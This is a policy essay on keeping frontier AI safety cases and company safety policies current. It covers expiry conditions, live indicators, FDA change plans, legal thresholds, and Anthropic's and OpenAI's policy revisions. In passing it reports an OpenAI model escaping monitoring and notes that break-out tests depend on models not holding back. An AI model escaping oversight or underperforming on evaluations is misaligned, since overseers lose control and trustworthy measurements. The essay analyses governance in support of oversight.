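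Other gaps would make such an expiry condition hard to write. The reviewers could not tell whether the "model" in the case included long-term memory, tools and surrounding software, so nobody could say whether adding a tool would require a new case. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The model's use could therefore spread through the company without clearly exceeding what the case covers.

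The reviewers also dispute that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. No one involved in either accident was hiding what they were doing. Knight's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the damage from CrowdStrike's update exceeds it. If one accepted change can do that much damage, a model could become dangerous while its stealth scores stay low, and an expiry condition tied to those scores would never take effect.

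The review took about four person-months of work over three months and appeared in April 2026, about a year after Google released the model. At the same effort, reviewing one case from each of twelve developers twice a year would take eight full-time reviewers, which is affordable. The three-month duration is a bigger problem, because time horizons that double every four months grow 1.7-fold in that time.

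### Safety cases linked to live measurements

Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed a faster method in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They borrowed it from automated driving, where the safety standard UL 4600 recommends *safety performance indicators*, which measure whether particular claims in a safety case still hold. The developer writes the case in a form that software can check and links its claims to these indicators. When an indicator crosses its limit, the software flags the affected part of the argument for people to revise.

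Suppose a developer claims that its filters are adequate if testers get past them in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. If the rate rises to 2 in 1,000, the software flags the claim and every conclusion that depends on it, so the developer finds out that day instead of at the next renewal. But Cârlan and her co-authors stress that the original argument must still be right. An indicator tied to a mistaken premise can stay within its limit while the danger grows, and DeepMind's use of stealth may be an example.

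OpenAI has moved towards short-lived approvals. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats full safety cases as a later goal, because each new level of capability brings complexity that aircraft and reactors do not have.

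OpenAI now also runs its break-out tests continuously, using its strongest models as the attackers. The tests therefore get harder as models improve, whereas a fixed test would get easier. They still depend on the models trying their best to escape.

### Changes approved in advance

Some changes are predictable enough for a regulator to approve in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through *predetermined change control plans*. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. Without a plan, a manufacturer needs a new application for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining the device's model can count as such a change.

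The guidance calls for three documents. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and specifies the results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

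Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans, and its maker plans to retrain it on images from more types of scanner. The plan might allow a new version to go to hospitals without a new application only if it finds at least 95% of the strokes in a test set. If the maker wants the program to diagnose tumours as well, it has to apply again, because that is a new use. It generally also has to go back to the FDA to change the plan itself.

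Approving changes in advance works for medical devices because each has a narrow purpose. Training a general-purpose model for one skill can change others, so a regulator that approved future models in advance would be approving abilities that nobody had measured. Advance approval suits safeguards better. A regulator could let a developer replace a filter whenever the new version blocks at least as many harmful requests on an independent test. The developer would still need a new review to raise the level of ability that triggers safeguards or to connect a model to a new class of tools.

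### Who may change a legal threshold

Legislators can also plan for change by letting another body alter a number in the law. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example if algorithms become more efficient. The Commission does this through a *delegated act*, which enters into force unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects.

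Under California's SB 53, only the legislature can change the law's definitions, including the one that contains the compute threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them.

| Route | Who decides | Time needed | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51 | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Preparation, then up to three months for objections, or six if extended | No known change to the threshold |
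| SB 53 | Legislature, after yearly recommendations | Usually about a year after a recommendation | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary legislation | Legislature | About a year for SB 53 from introduction to effect; over three years for the AI Act | Both laws came about this way |

A Californian bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. If time horizons double every four months, they would by then be eight times as long as when the department made its first recommendations. The Commission could act several times faster, but only if it examines the number often enough to see that it needs changing. Its power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

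Ziosi describes lawmakers as facing a dilemma about evidence, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and waiting can leave society exposed. A delegated power to revise a single number eases that dilemma, because an early mistake in the number is easier to correct. It doesn't help if compute turns out to be the wrong thing to measure, because changing the measure would take a new law.

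### Anthropic's third policy

A company can rewrite its own policy in weeks without outside approval. Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that, under the new version, the company would not stop work on a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

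Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. It also blames the speed of AI development and the lack of federal agreement on regulation.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the policy change by someone involved in it, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy. Earlier versions specifically said that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself "to the mast".

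Critics reply that people acted on that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the promise in practice. But he argues that the company still broke promises people had relied on, and that this made future agreements between companies and with governments harder. In a second post under the same title, he calls the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. The defence is a fair answer to the charge of deception but a weaker one to the charge of harm, since a clause allowing revision doesn't help someone who made an important decision based on the promise.

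Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July. The July version still commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it must match their protection or delay until it does.

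Neither commitment covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic therefore did not automatically have to stop when it found in November that it had met the threshold. The finding also left unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable.

Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic will accept some disadvantage without a binding pledge. It is weaker evidence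 of what the company would do if a delay meant losing its place among the leaders, which is when a pledge would matter most.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI is revising its policy for a different reason. The company says its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dates from 2023 (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

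OpenAI kept using the Preparedness Framework while rewriting it, and designated Astra as Critical under it on 1 September. At the end of September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. By 18 November it had introduced safety cases and reviews between stages of development, but it does not appear to have published a complete replacement for the old framework.

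Most of the changes OpenAI has announced add requirements, so the policy rewrite doesn't look like an attempt to escape the old thresholds. But until the new text is public, outsiders can't compare the two policies or tell which rule OpenAI has changed when it adds or withdraws a practice.

In December 2025, before either rewrite, SaferAI's researchers scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the industry's best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers also found that some commitments had become weaker over time without clear justification. They argue that unless companies log changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakened promise.

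### Tightening at once and loosening slowly

One remedy is an *asymmetric revision rule*, under which a company could tighten its policy immediately but could loosen it only after a delay and an outside review. To test the idea, the table classifies some of the changes in Anthropic's published record and assumes a 90-day delay.

| Change | Direction | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: replaces an automatic trigger for models that can copy themselves with a prompt for further tests | Looser | Wait and review |
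| May 2025: excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers its next security standard must stop | Looser | Wait and review |
| February 2026: drops the unconditional promise to pause | Looser | Wait and review |
| April 2026: lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews of risk reports | Tighter | Immediate |
| July 2026: requires public notice of redactions in risk reports | Tighter | Immediate |
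| July 2026: no longer shares fully unredacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance | Looser | Wait and review |
| July 2026: rewords the threshold for automated research | Disputed | Someone has to classify it |

A 90-day delay on relaxing safety requirements would have mattered most in May 2025. Anthropic relaxed a requirement in its security standard on 14 May, eight days before it activated the standard and had to meet the requirement. It had a plausible reason. The standard addressed the danger of large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which Anthropic thought more likely to result from a way around the filters than from an employee stealing the weights. With the delay, the stricter wording would have applied until 12 August, and an outside reviewer could have examined that reason before the change took effect.

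Delaying the change in February 2026 would have harmed Anthropic very little because, by its own account, the situation it was preparing for had "not yet arisen". No developer had yet paused while less careful ones moved ahead. Anthropic could have announced the change, invited criticism for three months and kept the old promise in the meantime.

The threshold for automated research is a harder case. Anthropic's July wording makes clear that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant or slows. The company explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of accelerating self-improvement. Someone who had read the old wording more broadly would call this a loosening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July, a week after the change,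 posed little catastrophic risk, even if the company had already crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, so the new wording delayed that finding by a few months at most. Still, a company should not be the only judge of whether its own change is a clarification.

Published reasons help outsiders make that judgement. Anthropic keeps a log of policy changes, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on revisions since the previous report, including changed thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. The company's rule for its safety goals is softer. It will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious merely because it cannot meet them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the wording of former goals. It records, for instance, that in October 2026 the company met a goal for testing its own filters, ahead of the target date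 of 1 January 2027. The archive will be more useful when the company misses a goal and wants to change it.

SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But Anthropic handles its legal duties in compliance documents separate from its main policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi), the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticises one of these documents as weaker than the main policy and says it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. The duty to justify changes may therefore not cover the promises that people pay most attention to.

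Independent approval would go further. At present, Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Trust already has to approve the outside reviewers of risk reports, so giving it a veto over loosened rules would be a small step, but the Trust is still part of the company's own governance. In November, Amodei proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, with regulators able to block training or release. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. The details of such a law matter. Calvin objects that an earlier draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden much state law and made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system.

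The argument against rigid rules is that early thresholds are often wrong, and Anthropic's experience supports it. Its first policy would have required stronger safeguards for models with self-copying abilities, but the company concluded that those abilities did not need them. It also concluded that testing every three months was too rushed, and later that fixed lists of controls were too rigid for future models. A company that could not correct such mistakes would spend effort on the wrong dangers.

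That is a strong argument against permanent rules, but a three-month delay still allows corrections. Suppose a share *q* of proposals to loosen a rule are mistakes, outside review catches a share *r* of these, and a mistake that gets through lasts *T* months at a cost of *D* a month. Each sound proposal has to wait *m* months at a cost of *c* a month. Ignoring the cost of the review itself, the delay is worthwhile if

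q × r × T × D > (1 − q) × m × c.

If a fifth of proposals to loosen a standard are mistaken, review catches half of those, and a mistake lasts a year, then a three-month delay for review is worthwhile whenever a month of inadequate protection does more harm than two months of needless restriction. That condition is easy to meet for catastrophic dangers, but it may not hold for a minor reporting rule, in which case a shorter delay or none would make sense.

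Developers may also avoid strict rules if loosening them later is slow, because they could be stuck with a threshold that is too cautious. Expiry dates can reduce this problem if they apply to new restrictions as well as to approvals. For example, a developer could tighten a rule for six months while it gathers evidence. The old rule would then return unless the developer confirmed the change, and only confirmed rules would need outside review before the developer could loosen them.
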